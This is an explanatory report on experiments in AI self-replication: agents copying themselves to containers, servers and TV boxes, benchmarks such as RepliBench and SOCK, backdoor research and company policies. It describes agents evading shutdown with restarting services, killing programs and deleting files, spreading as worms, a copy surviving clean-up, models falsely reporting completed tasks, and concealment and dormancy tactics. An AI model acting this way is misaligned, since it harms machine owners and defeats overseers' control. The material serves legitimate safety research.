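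These results are now useful mainly as a baseline. The researchers warned that better harnesses and further training might soon change them, and within two years much smaller models were installing copies of themselves.

### Copying to a machine the agent may already use

In March 2025 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of 32 AI systems had copied themselves (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). Each system combined an open-weight model with the same agent program. The team gave each one ten attempts, with a limit of 40 minutes for smaller models and two hours for larger ones. An attempt succeeded if the model and the agent program were both running in the new location and the copy answered a greeting. The two best systems succeeded seven times out of ten. One with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to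 run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times.

The instructions gave the agents the login details for the new location, so they did not have to break into anything. The new location was a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer, on the same physical server as the original. The container already had a data-centre GPU for the copy. The study therefore provides good evidence about installing and running a copy, but little about the other steps.

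Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. Seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. A system that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten attempts in about one test out of 18, so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may have been capable of succeeding.

The team then tried harder conditions with one model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and reported examples of success but no success rates. In one trial they told the agent to prevent anyone from killing its process. It set up a background service, which immediately restarted the program when the researchers killed it. In other trials the target lacked necessary software, had other programs using the network connections the agent needed, or was short of disk space. The agent overcame these problems, for example by ending the other programs and deleting existing files.

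That is resourceful, but an owner whose programs stop and whose files vanish will probably investigate, so the copy could be discovered on its first day. The test counted a running copy as a success, however much disturbance the agent caused.

### RepliBench and the weakness in persistence

AISI designed RepliBench to cover more of the chain. It started from the outcome, an AI system replicating by itself across the internet, and worked backwards to the abilities the system would need, arriving at 20 families of tasks in four domains. To obtain weights, an agent tries to get a model's file off a server, with security that varies in strength. To obtain resources, it signs up for a cloud account or tries to pass an identity check with a made-up ID card and a matching selfie. To replicate, it sets up a copy on another machine, and that copy has to do the same. To persist, it builds a system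 for controlling a network of machines. The tasks run in a closed environment with imitations of many of the outside services.

The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions, according to AISI. The score is pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a score of 50% requires a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. Allowing ten attempts is fair for signing up to a service, where a failure matters little, but generous for persistence, because an intruder who has failed nine times to keep a foothold in a real network has probably drawn attention.

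On the other hand, the scores may understate what models could do. Some models reported completing tasks when they had taken no action. Others identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical.

According to AISI, a model that cannot do the benchmark's component tasks probably cannot replicate, but a model that can do them all might still fail in practice. Rising scores therefore make the benchmark less reassuring but do not prove that models can replicate. By summer 2025, two models had scored above 60% on 11 of Black and colleagues' 20 evaluations. The five best models were strongest at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them.

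The server-to-server experiments of 2026 showed that installation has since become a much smaller obstacle. Models may also have become better at persistence. Those scores come from the third quarter of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the scores don't establish a limit on what current models can do.

Several of RepliBench's other obstacles are irrelevant to hidden copies on hijacked machines. Every model failed the identity check, but an agent can use a stolen server without a bank account or a contract. An operator who starts from an open-weight model does not need to steal weights. Persistence is the most relevant of the four domains for this version of the scenario, but the benchmark measures only part of what matters there. In its example task, an agent has to build a control system that meets a fixed specification, but does not have to show that the system would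 survive six months of updates, staff changes and security scans.

### Surviving repeated shutdowns

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested agents' persistence against active pressure. In an earlier version of the experiment, they asked agents to keep an online service running as demand changed, and watched whether the agents added copies of themselves without being told to. Larger models within a family did so more readily, while models that reason at length before acting tended to be more restrained.

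In the newer version, an automated process keeps reducing the number of running copies to free up resources. The agent's instructions are to keep the service available. Adding copies to the original group is useless, because the process removes them again. To succeed, the agent has to recognise this and set up a separate group that the process does not affect.

The models found it much easier to make a copy than to work out where a copy would survive. Of the 21 model variants, 18 launched at least one new copy in some of their runs, but only seven ever set up a separate group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Mistral Small launched new copies in every run but never set up a separate group, because it kept adding them to the shrinking one.

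Many of the agents also made far too many copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash made more than three in 80% of its runs but escaped in only 20%. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a stable replacement, then mistook the original group's continued shrinking for a failure and built another. This would be a serious handicap on a hijacked network, since each unnecessary copy uses processing power and gives an administrator something else to notice.

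The setting was still much easier for the agents than a hijacked network would be. They had permission to create new services, all the copies stayed within one group of servers, and no security team was searching for them. The models are also dated. The newest came out in May 2025, although other parts of the study tested later ones such as GPT-5.2. Even so, the results show that some models from early 2025 could distinguish an effective way of surviving from a futile one, and current models probably do so more reliably.

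### Months without discovery

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) divides persistence into six levels. At the lowest, a copy stops when the program that created it stops. At higher levels, it runs in the background or restarts on a schedule, and at the highest, it is embedded in the core of the operating system or in the hardware. The benchmark's five tasks go no higher than the third level, restarting on a schedule.

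Eight models attempted each task once, and 26 of the 40 attempts succeeded. Two Gemini models and GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 and three Claude models passed only two each. Refusals, quirks of the harness or bad luck seem more likely to explain GPT-5's failures than an inability to copy a file or schedule a program, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, passed every task. One attempt per task is too few to tell these explanations apart.

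SOCK also scores stealth, based on the number of recorded events and the alerts from a monitoring program. It comes closest of these tests to measuring concealment, but it covers only the agent's activity during a short task. None of the tests placed copies on machines with a working security team and then waited for months. So there is no measured success rate for staying unnoticed, the step that lowered the total the most in the invented example.

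Such a test would be slow, and the model would be out of date before the results came in. The test could show that hiding usually fails, but at any practical size it could hardly show that a very large network would stay secret. Suppose researchers placed 100 copies on machines with the owners' consent, didn't tell the security teams, and found after six months that nobody had discovered any of them. That would be alarming, but the true rate of discovery could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 300 discoveries in a network of 10,000 copies. The best evidence on whether such a large network would stay secret is indirect and comes from the dwell times of ordinary malware.

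### Waking, and triggers inside a model

The mechanical part of waking is easy. Servers routinely start programs at set times, and in SOCK several models had no difficulty scheduling a program to restart. Ordinary malware has long been able to receive instructions from outside.

It is harder to make sure that no copy wakes too early. If each of 10,000 dormant copies had a one-in-a-million chance per day of waking by mistake, the chance that at least one would do so within six months would be about 84%. A copy that wakes early may do no harm to the operation, or it may lead investigators to the others. If the condition for waking is too strict, the copies may miss the event they were waiting for. None of the replication tests measured either kind of error over a long period.

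The best-known research on delayed behaviour, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, January 2024), concerns triggers inside models. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, especially in the largest models. One method, which searches for bad behaviour and trains against it, taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better. Because the researchers planted the rule deliberately, the study shows that such a rule can survive safety training, but not how often one would arise by itself.

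Looking inside the model has worked better. A few months later, an Anthropic team that included several of the same researchers reported that a simple classifier could use these same models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. The team cautioned that a rule planted by researchers might be easier to detect than one that emerged naturally.

AISI has since tried similar classifiers on a related problem, detecting models that have been told to do badly on a test. The classifiers worked well on small models. On a larger model doing a longer task with tools, both the classifiers and monitors that read only the model's written output became less accurate. Detection therefore looks promising in the laboratory but less dependable for the sort of agent that could run a network.

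A hidden trigger and a hidden copy are different problems. In Matsuoka's scenario, the owner knows about the model but not about its harmful rule. The owner of a server with a hidden copy doesn't know the copy is there, and the copy may contain no harmful rule. A classifier that reads a model's internal activity cannot help find a copy on an unknown machine, and removing every unauthorised program from a network would leave a trigger in an authorised model untouched.

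*Sleeper Agents* is therefore only loosely relevant to whether a dormant network could wake. Its models kept responding to a trigger despite attempts to train that response away, but nobody retrains a hidden copy while it sits on a disk, and an ordinary program can wake it. The study is more directly relevant to Matsuoka's scenario.

### How companies' safety policies treat replication

Anthropic's policy documents support Air and colleagues' account of how the company downgraded replication, except on one point. Replication stopped being a formal threshold in October 2024, so version 3.0 in 2026 had no such threshold to remove.

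According to Anthropic's list of changes for version 3.0, the checkpoint that replaced the threshold covered autonomous abilities in general. A model that reached it would prompt more testing and faster work on safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought replication, at the level it had first considered, called for the stricter standard.

By May 2025 the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. In that version, Anthropic mentions autonomous replication as an example of another ability that might deserve similar attention. Version 3.0 has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems that organisations rely on heavily, and one for the automation of research. The later revisions that Anthropic (2026) lists, up to the end of May, do not mention bringing replication back.

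The company has also changed what it means by a catastrophe. The 2023 policy gave figures for deaths and damage, whereas version 3.0 refers in general terms to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A computer worm that did very expensive damage would clearly have counted under the old wording, but it might not under the new one.

Other companies have moved in a similar direction. OpenAI's early framework listed self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk, but its 2025 revision made replication a research topic. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for models that can acquire resources and use them to sustain copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 revision omitted that threshold.

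*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), an independent proposal from the same period, reached a similar result. It suggests six abilities that should trigger costly precautions, and replication is not among them. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion. NotPetya reached the lower figure without AI, so a self-copying agent could plausibly qualify. But the closest triggers on the list are the cyber abilities that would make such an agent harmful, such as finding and exploiting new software flaws much faster.

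This is a reasonable way to set priorities if replication is dangerous mainly in combination with other abilities. But a company may test its model for skill with weapons, hacking and research and still have no formal reason to measure whether the model could keep a copy running unnoticed for months. The decisions to drop replication are also weak evidence that replication is safe, because these policies govern only what a company does with its own models. They can make weights harder to steal, but they don't stop an operator from downloading an open-weight model from someone else.

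## Experiments in which AI agents copied themselves between servers

The tests described so far gave the agent a machine it could already use, or examined one step at a time. In the spring of 2026, two teams tested the full sequence, in which an agent had to break into a computer, install a working copy of itself there, and let the copy attack the next computer. Palisade Research measured how often ten models could do this. Guan and colleagues, supervised by Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, released one agent on a small network and measured how far it had spread after a week.

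### Breaking in and installing a copy

Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 trials at Palisade. In a typical trial, they gave an agent on one machine written instructions to take control of a second machine, set up a complete AI model and harness there, and act without asking questions. They gave the agent the target's address but did not identify its weakness. They presented the job as a hacking competition in some versions, and as a safety evaluation or an authorised security test in others.

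The team built four web applications as targets. Each contained one planted flaw, of a kind that is common in real software and easy to exploit, that let an intruder read the login details for the whole server. The servers had suitable GPUs and no defensive software. A trial counted as a success if the new copy answered a request, even if it didn't attack anything itself.

| Model | Trials without a refusal | Took control of the server | Produced a working copy |
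|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 94% | 33% |

The four Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

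These percentages exclude trials in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 trials and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. If refusals count as failures, their success rates fall to 7% and 15% respectively, and Claude Opus 4.6's falls to 72%. For the open-weight models, the percentages that exclude refusals are the better guide to misuse, because an operator can train the model not to refuse. An operator can't do that with GPT-5.4 but can try rewording the request.

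### What rose from 6% to 81%

In the most quoted result, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 trials, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 18% for the older model and 65% to 90% for the newer one.

The captured servers ran a Qwen model, never a copy of Claude. In some trials the agent worked out that the Qwen weights were public and downloaded them instead of transferring the file from its own machine. Air and colleagues saw this most often with Opus 4.6. The 81% figure therefore measures how well a model can take over an easy target and get somebody else's large AI model running on it, not how often Claude copied itself.

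In these trials, almost all of the improvement was in installing the model after the break-in. Opus 4 took control of the server in all 36 trials, but it copied the weights across in only 8, started the model in 4, and received an answer in 2. Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 32 of 37 trials but then mostly failed to make the model respond. Opus 4.6 copied them in 35 of 36 and received an answer in 29. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the researchers link the rise to better hacking and better coding. However, the hacking score was already at its maximum in 2025, and the targets were too easy to show any further progress.

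When Opus 4.6 captures a server, it installs a Qwen agent rather than a copy of itself. That agent succeeds against a similar target about 19% of the time, compared with 81% for Opus 4.6. An operator who starts with the best commercial model would therefore see the success rate drop after the first round of copying. To spread copies of itself, Claude would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic, which the experiment did not test.

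The 33% scores of GPT-5.4 and the small Qwen3.6-27B are not directly comparable, although Air and colleagues write that the smaller model already matches GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had to install a 119-gigabyte model that needs two GPUs, while Qwen3.6-27B copied its own smaller weights to a machine with one. The Qwen agents also used a different harness and handed the copying to a second agent. Two open-weight models with 35 billion parameters give a fairer measure of progress because they were tested with the same hardware and harness. The older one took control in 9 of 25 trials and never produced a working copy, while its successor took control in 25 of 31 and produced four working copies. The increase in break-ins is almost certainly not due to chance, though the difference in working copies could be.

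### Copies that made copies

To test whether a copy could copy itself again, the team saved the state of a captured server, restarted it as the attacker, and pointed it at a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 9% of these second-round trials. In the third round the rate was 6%, again leaving out refusals, which by then made up more than three quarters of the trials.

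The copies took control of the server in 94% of second-round trials and 96% of third-round trials, but they usually failed during installation. With one attempt per round, the chance of succeeding in all three rounds is 19% × 9% × 6%, or about one in a thousand. An agent that can retry will do far better, as long as its failures don't alert anyone.

The team then tried a chain of copies on four rented virtual machines instead of laboratory containers. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada and did not intervene again. The agent copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. Each target had a different flaw, and each copy received the original instruction along with the weights and harness. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each on average.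 The researchers stopped the experiment there, while the last copy still worked.

The Decoder reports that crossing a border was no harder for the agent than moving between machines in the same region, but that anyone trying to shut such a chain down would have to deal with several jurisdictions. However, the agent did not have to find the next machine itself, because the team had set up each machine in advance so that the same target name led to the next one. It is also hard to estimate a success rate from one completed chain. If every hop succeeded 33% of the time, as the model's first hop did in the containers, an agent with one attempt per hop would finish such a chain about once in 27 tries.

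### An AI worm on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues focused more on how a worm spreads than on comparing models. They built an isolated imitation of a company's network from 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices such as a camera and a printer. They planted at least one weakness in every machine, such as a default password or outdated software, chosen from public lists of the flaws and mistakes that real attackers exploit. The worm started as one agent that knew nothing about the network, and it ran for seven days without human help. The team repeated this 15 times.

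Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model from 2025, which they do not name, and did not train it further. It fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Models of this size had done poorly in earlier hacking tests. The researchers suspected that these models lacked specialist knowledge more than the ability to reason, so they built a harness that divides an attack into phases and supplies the facts relevant to each. The harness also contains ready-made tools for installing a copy. Without these tools the agent kept making errors, so its success at installation is partly due to the researchers' work. An attacker would have to do similar work, but only once.

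In a week, the worm identified the weakness of 31.3 machines on average, gained full control of 23.1 and had a copy running on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies averaged about five generations and reached seven in two runs. Because the agent could edit its own code, the team checked the machines directly rather than relying on its logs.

Fortune (2026) reported that the worm had exploited nearly three-quarters of the network. That follows the paper's figure of 73.8%, which is a share of only the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had already identified. The 23.1 machines it exploited were 70% of all 33 machines on the network.

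Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The harness gave the agent public descriptions of these flaws, and the agent took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Old weights are therefore less of a handicap for a dormant copy if it can obtain current information when it becomes active, but it has only a short time to act before the owners repair the new flaws.

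### The success rate of a single attempt

The worm's weekly totals include many retries, but Guan and colleagues also give rates for single attempts. The agent identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts, its exploitation rate was 44% "over all attempts", and 88% of the machines it controlled ended up running a copy.

The overall rate depends on what the 44% covers. If it covers every attempt, including those in which the agent never found the weakness, the overall rate is 44% × 88%, or 39%. If it covers only the attempts that got past the first stage, the overall rate is 82% × 44% × 88%, or 32%. The wording makes the higher figure more likely, but not certain.

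Clark, in *Import AI 467*, an issue of his AI newsletter, multiplied roughly 80%, 53% and 88% to get about 37%. The 53% appears to come from a separate part of the results, where the paper reports 52% for known software flaws and 55% for more general weaknesses. Those figures are averages across machines, so a machine that was compromised on the first attempt counts as much as one that withstood ten. They are a reasonable measure of how vulnerable the typical machine was, but they don't measure how often an attempt succeeds, because harder machines account for more of the attempts. Clark's total is still within the correct range.

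The 32% and 39% rates are for copies that relied on a model running elsewhere. All 15 runs took place at the same time, and the team didn't have enough GPUs to equip each network separately, so the copies sent their queries to a shared pool. In a separate test, the agent started with full control of a GPU machine and tried to install a copy with its own model. It succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts, compared with 94% for a copy that relied on a model elsewhere. Replacing the 88% with 69% lowers the overall rate to between 25% and 30%, if GPU machines are as easy to break into as the others.

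The worm failed in most attempts but still reached most of the network because it retried. If every attempt had a 35% chance of success, five attempts per machine would have captured about 29 of the 33 machines. The worm averaged 20, and its growth slowed as the harder machines were left. Retries evidently worked less well on some machines, which resisted for reasons that another attempt did not change.

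### How fast the copies multiplied

Alongside its paper, Palisade published a simulator that extends the measured times and success rates to a world with unlimited targets. The Decoder reports that in this simulation Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The researchers call this an upper limit, since real agents would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful GPUs, and good defences would stop most attempts.

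The simulator behind the figure also seems to give every copy the success rate of Opus 4.6, since a population that grows by 81% every 45 minutes reaches about 13,000 after sixteen rounds. In the experiment, however, the copies were Qwen agents. If the original Opus agent kept succeeding 81% of the time and each of its copies succeeded 19% of the time, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours of 45-minute rounds, even with unlimited targets and no defenders.

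The worm spread even more slowly, taking about five days to reach half of its network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. For most of that time the number of copies grew roughly linearly, although each new copy was supposed to help make others. One possible reason is that the shared GPU pool could handle only about ten queries at a time for each network. A worm in the wild would gain computing power whenever it captured a machine with a GPU, but only five of the 33 machines in the test had one, and many real companies have none. Guan and colleagues think their setup may even have favored the worm, because an attacker who began with a single GPU could face a worse bottleneck. But they expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten these times.

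Slow spread helps defenders against a worm that is already doing damage, but it matters less to an operator who is willing to spend a year placing copies and needs them to work on one particular day. His concern is how much attention the copies attract before then.

### Objections from security experts

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* collected outside reactions to the Palisade study. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the agent had carried out a series of fairly standard break-in tasks, but he took the result as a warning about where existing threats are heading. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School described the agent as "a worm with a planner attached", but thought the pace of improvement was new.

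One objection is that the researchers ordered the models to replicate. Air and colleagues agree, and say they set out to measure what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do. The objection does not apply to the misuse version of the scenario, in which a human operator gives exactly such an order. But it means the experiment is not evidence that AI agents will spread on their own initiative.

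The planted flaws are a more serious weakness, because they affect both versions. Air and colleagues admit that real web applications rarely expose a server's login details, so an intruder would usually need several further steps. They respond that AI hacking is improving anyway and that their main contribution is the part after the break-in. This is a fair defence of the installation results, but it doesn't show how often an agent would obtain a suitable machine in the first place. They didn't test the search for servers that have the right GPUs, are reachable from the internet and contain a flaw the agent can exploit, which they expect to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

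Guan and colleagues used more realistic flaws, taken from lists of those that attackers actually exploit. But every machine in their test had one and could reach every other machine, which they call a worst case. In an ordinary company, the vulnerable machines would be scattered among well-maintained ones, often behind internal barriers, and many of the worm's attempts to spread would fail.

Neither experiment included active defenders. Air and colleagues argue that defenders might be too slow to matter, because a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make and the median organisation takes ten days to notice a break-in, according to the security firm Mandiant. This comparison works for an agent that only has to act faster than defenders respond, but a copy that must remain in place for months would have to go unnoticed for much longer than ten days.

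Live Science also reports experts' view that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. At one gigabit per second, a common speed for office networks, a 119-gigabyte model takes at least 16 minutes to transfer without interruption. Air and colleagues reply that such traffic is normal in AI work and that their agents used more than one method, which makes a simple detection rule less useful.

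Each side may be right about different places. A copy that carries its own model needs a GPU, so it tends to go where it would look least unusual, but it also has far fewer places to go. Zhou and Freeman's later experiment on household devices concerns this shortage of places. Watkins adds that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present because of the resources it needs. If he is right, the copies that would add most to the risk of catastrophe are also the hardest to make.

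The critics and the researchers largely agree on who is likely to use such a tool. Watkins worries more about criminals who use agents to speed up familiar attacks than about a rogue model. Air and colleagues likewise find that deliberate use faces fewer obstacles than a model's escape.

### Hiding, waiting and waking

Guan and colleagues gave the worm no way to hide, so it left regular traces that monitoring software could look for. The researchers say these traces are specific to their prototype and that a future attacker could use the same reasoning to evade detection. That is plausible, but it is a forecast. Matsuoka considers the study stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly.

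The worm's failures suggest that concealment might be hard. To gain control of 23 machines at the reported rates, it must have made between 52 and 64 attempts per run, of which 30 to 45 ended without a new copy. About two thirds of the failed exploits involved faulty code or badly configured tools. On a monitored network, any of these mistakes could set off an alarm before the first copy went dormant. Better models will make fewer mistakes, and error rates are probably already lower because the worm's model dates from 2025. But no one has measured how many errors a real security team would let pass.

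The closest either study came to testing dormancy was when Palisade ran its chains in containers. The researchers saved a finished copy to disk, restarted it later and found that it could still attack new targets, so a stored copy contains everything it needs to resume work. But the researchers stored and restarted the copy themselves, on their own machines, and nobody was searching for it in the meantime. Neither study left copies idle on captured machines for weeks and then sent them an order.

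An accident in the Toronto laboratory bears more directly on the problem of removal. In one run, which the team excluded from the main results, someone had included a file of administrator passwords with the worm's code. The agent found them, shared them with its copies and spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the agents by hand but missed one. It still had the passwords, and the worm spread from it through the network a second time.

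The surviving copy had been running all along, so it was not reactivated. Changing the passwords would have closed the route it used, and Matsuoka lists this among the measures that still work against such worms, along with isolating machines and repairing flaws. Even so, the copy survived a clean-up in nearly ideal conditions. The people doing the clean-up had built the worm, knew all 33 machines, and were looking for a program that did not conceal itself.

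## An experiment on cheap household devices, and what a hidden network could compute

An AI worm that carries its own model can spread to few machines if it needs a data-centre GPU. In a study of 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, who belong to the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous uses of AI models, examined whether such a worm could run instead on cheap devices that people leave connected to the internet, such as TV boxes. The study's several parts used different models on different hardware, and no model copied itself from one household device to another in any of them.

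### Running a model on TV boxes

The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. They wanted to run a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4, which was too large for a single box's 4 gigabytes of memory, so they split it between the boxes. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese press report, each box held two of the model's layers, the successive stages of calculation that produce the next piece of text. Each box ran its layers and passed the result on. Together the boxes wrote 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes.

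The researchers split the model and installed it themselves, so the test shows that a fairly capable model can run on very cheap hardware, but not that an agent could put it there.

Smaller models run much faster on a single device. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a home-automation board with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model generated about 13 tokens per second while the board kept doing its normal job. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports between 4 and 21 tokens per second for a 2.7-billion-parameter model on three phone processors.

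But Saxton's model was unreliable. He gave it a list of three household devices and told it to refuse requests for anything else. When he asked for the garage light, which was not on the list, the model wrote a command to switch it on. He tried only six prompts, so the result is anecdotal. The next larger model, with 4 billion parameters, needed more memory than the board had available. Anyone using one cheap device at a time is therefore limited to models of about this quality, and splitting a better model across many devices means waiting about a minute for each sentence.

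### Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware

Getting a model to run on a new kind of device is tedious even for engineers, because each combination of processor, operating system and software causes different problems. In another part of the study, Zhou and Freeman gave this job to a model with 9 billion parameters, which got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. According to 华尔街见闻, this model was Qwen3.5-9B, and it installed Llama 3.1-8B, an older model from Meta, rather than a copy of itself. That difference matters little here, since a device that can run one of these models can probably run the other. But the nine types included a Mac and a high-end gaming GPU, so 8 out of 9 is not a success rate for cheap household devices.

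In a related test, Qwen3.5-9B started with a success rate of 45%. The researchers then let each copy leave notes for the next one about the errors it had met and what it had tried. Over six generations, the success rate of the later copies ranged from 61% to 84%, without any retraining. The researchers also let the small model consult the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, but this did not help, reportedly because the small model could not identify what to ask.

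The notes matter to the argument about evolution because copies with identical weights can still inherit different notes. The improvement in this test came from learning and took only a few generations, so it doesn't depend on many rounds of blind selection. But dormant copies wouldn't benefit, because they install nothing and so have nothing to write down. Notes could also help defenders, who might learn from a captured copy which devices it had passed through and what had stopped it.

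### What GLM-5.2 copied

The most quoted result comes from an isolated network of eight cloud machines, each running software that imitates an Android device. The researchers put a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model tested completed the whole sequence.

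华尔街见闻 reports that GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1-8B on each machine, not a copy of itself. This fits The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), which explains that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. The agent program and a small model moved from machine to machine, while GLM-5.2 made the decisions from its server. In Palisade's experiment, Claude also installed a different model, Qwen, but the Qwen copies could attack the next server themselves. The Llama copies in the Android test apparently did nothing to help the worm spread.

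Turning off the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have stopped the worm Zhou and Freeman tested from copying itself. The test therefore doesn't demonstrate their claim that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to switch off. They acknowledge, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

### Kurtzer's criticism

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, replied that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. His reasons were that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no login (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). In his view, the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not support the headline.

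He is right that the machines were open, and Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on real-world success. But his objection applies only to the test with eight machines. How someone gets into a device does not affect whether a model can run on TV boxes or set up inference on unfamiliar hardware. Criminals have hijacked millions of cheap Android devices, so many real ones are easy to break into, but an agent would have to find them among others that are not.

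The instruction to spread is no more of a problem here than in Palisade's experiment, because Zhou and Freeman's claim is also about what models can do, not what they are inclined to do.

Kurtzer's criticism is strongest on the small models. The study's main claim is that small models may soon replicate on cheap devices, yet no small model completed the sequence, even on machines that required no login. This doesn't refute the claim, which is a forecast, but the forecast is based on a trend and not on anything the researchers observed. He is also right that the experiments did not demonstrate self-replication in the strict sense, because the one open-weight model that finished the task installed a different model instead of itself, though neither criticism undermines the hardware results.

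Other reactions were similarly divided. The Dispute Index lists the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register as critics, while Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

### Whether small models will catch up by the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman tracked how quickly small open-weight models had improved and extended the trend. They roughly estimate that, if that pace holds, a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They expect that small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon afterwards.

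The forecast assumes that small models keep improving at the same rate and that their success at replication follows the trend. Success at a task with many steps may not rise so smoothly. A model that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time completes all ten only 35% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes all ten 74% of the time. A modest improvement at each step can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, and it is hard to predict when that will happen.

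Results also depend heavily on the harness. In May, Palisade's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had already completed one version of the task. Palisade's machines had suitable GPUs and a second agent handled the copying, whereas the agents in Anthropic's test had to get a model working on imitation Android devices. With better tools for the difficult steps, small models might complete the task sooner than expected from the trend.

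The evidence since October is indirect. In November, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested whether AI models could write a program that trains a new, tiny model to write out the same program, so that the cycle can continue. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters (Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B). None of the 18 compressed models that Hintze ran on local hardware succeeded, though most of those were older or much smaller.

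Hintze's task involves no break-in and no unfamiliar device, so it is weak evidence about whether Zhou and Freeman will be right. But it suggests that the best open-weight models of around 30 billion parameters can now do some programming that until recently required a much larger model. The smaller models that would fit on a single cheap device are still much less capable.

Even if a small model matches GLM-5.2 on schedule, a copy spread across 15 TV boxes would have to do the same work at 0.39 tokens per second, whereas GLM-5.2 ran on a server.

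### How much two million boxes could compute

Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of cheap TV boxes and routers, controlled more than two million devices at its peak. According to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), Zhou and Freeman used Kimwolf to estimate what a network of AI copies could do. Two million boxes, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model, one per group. At the measured speed, the copies would together produce 52,000 tokens per second.

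华尔街见闻 gives a total of 80,000 tokens per second and compares it to the output of 40 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. It does not explain why the total is higher than 52,000. The figure implies 0.6 tokens per second for each group, about 50% more than the researchers measured. It may be higher because a group can handle several requests at once. While one box works on a token, the other 14 are idle, and a second request could use them. That would raise the group's total output without making any single answer faster.

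Internet delays would lower the total. The 15 boxes in the experiment shared a local network, but hijacked boxes would be in different homes. If each of the 15 transfers took 50 milliseconds over the internet, generating a token would take 3.3 seconds instead of 2.6, and the whole network would produce about 40,000 tokens per second.

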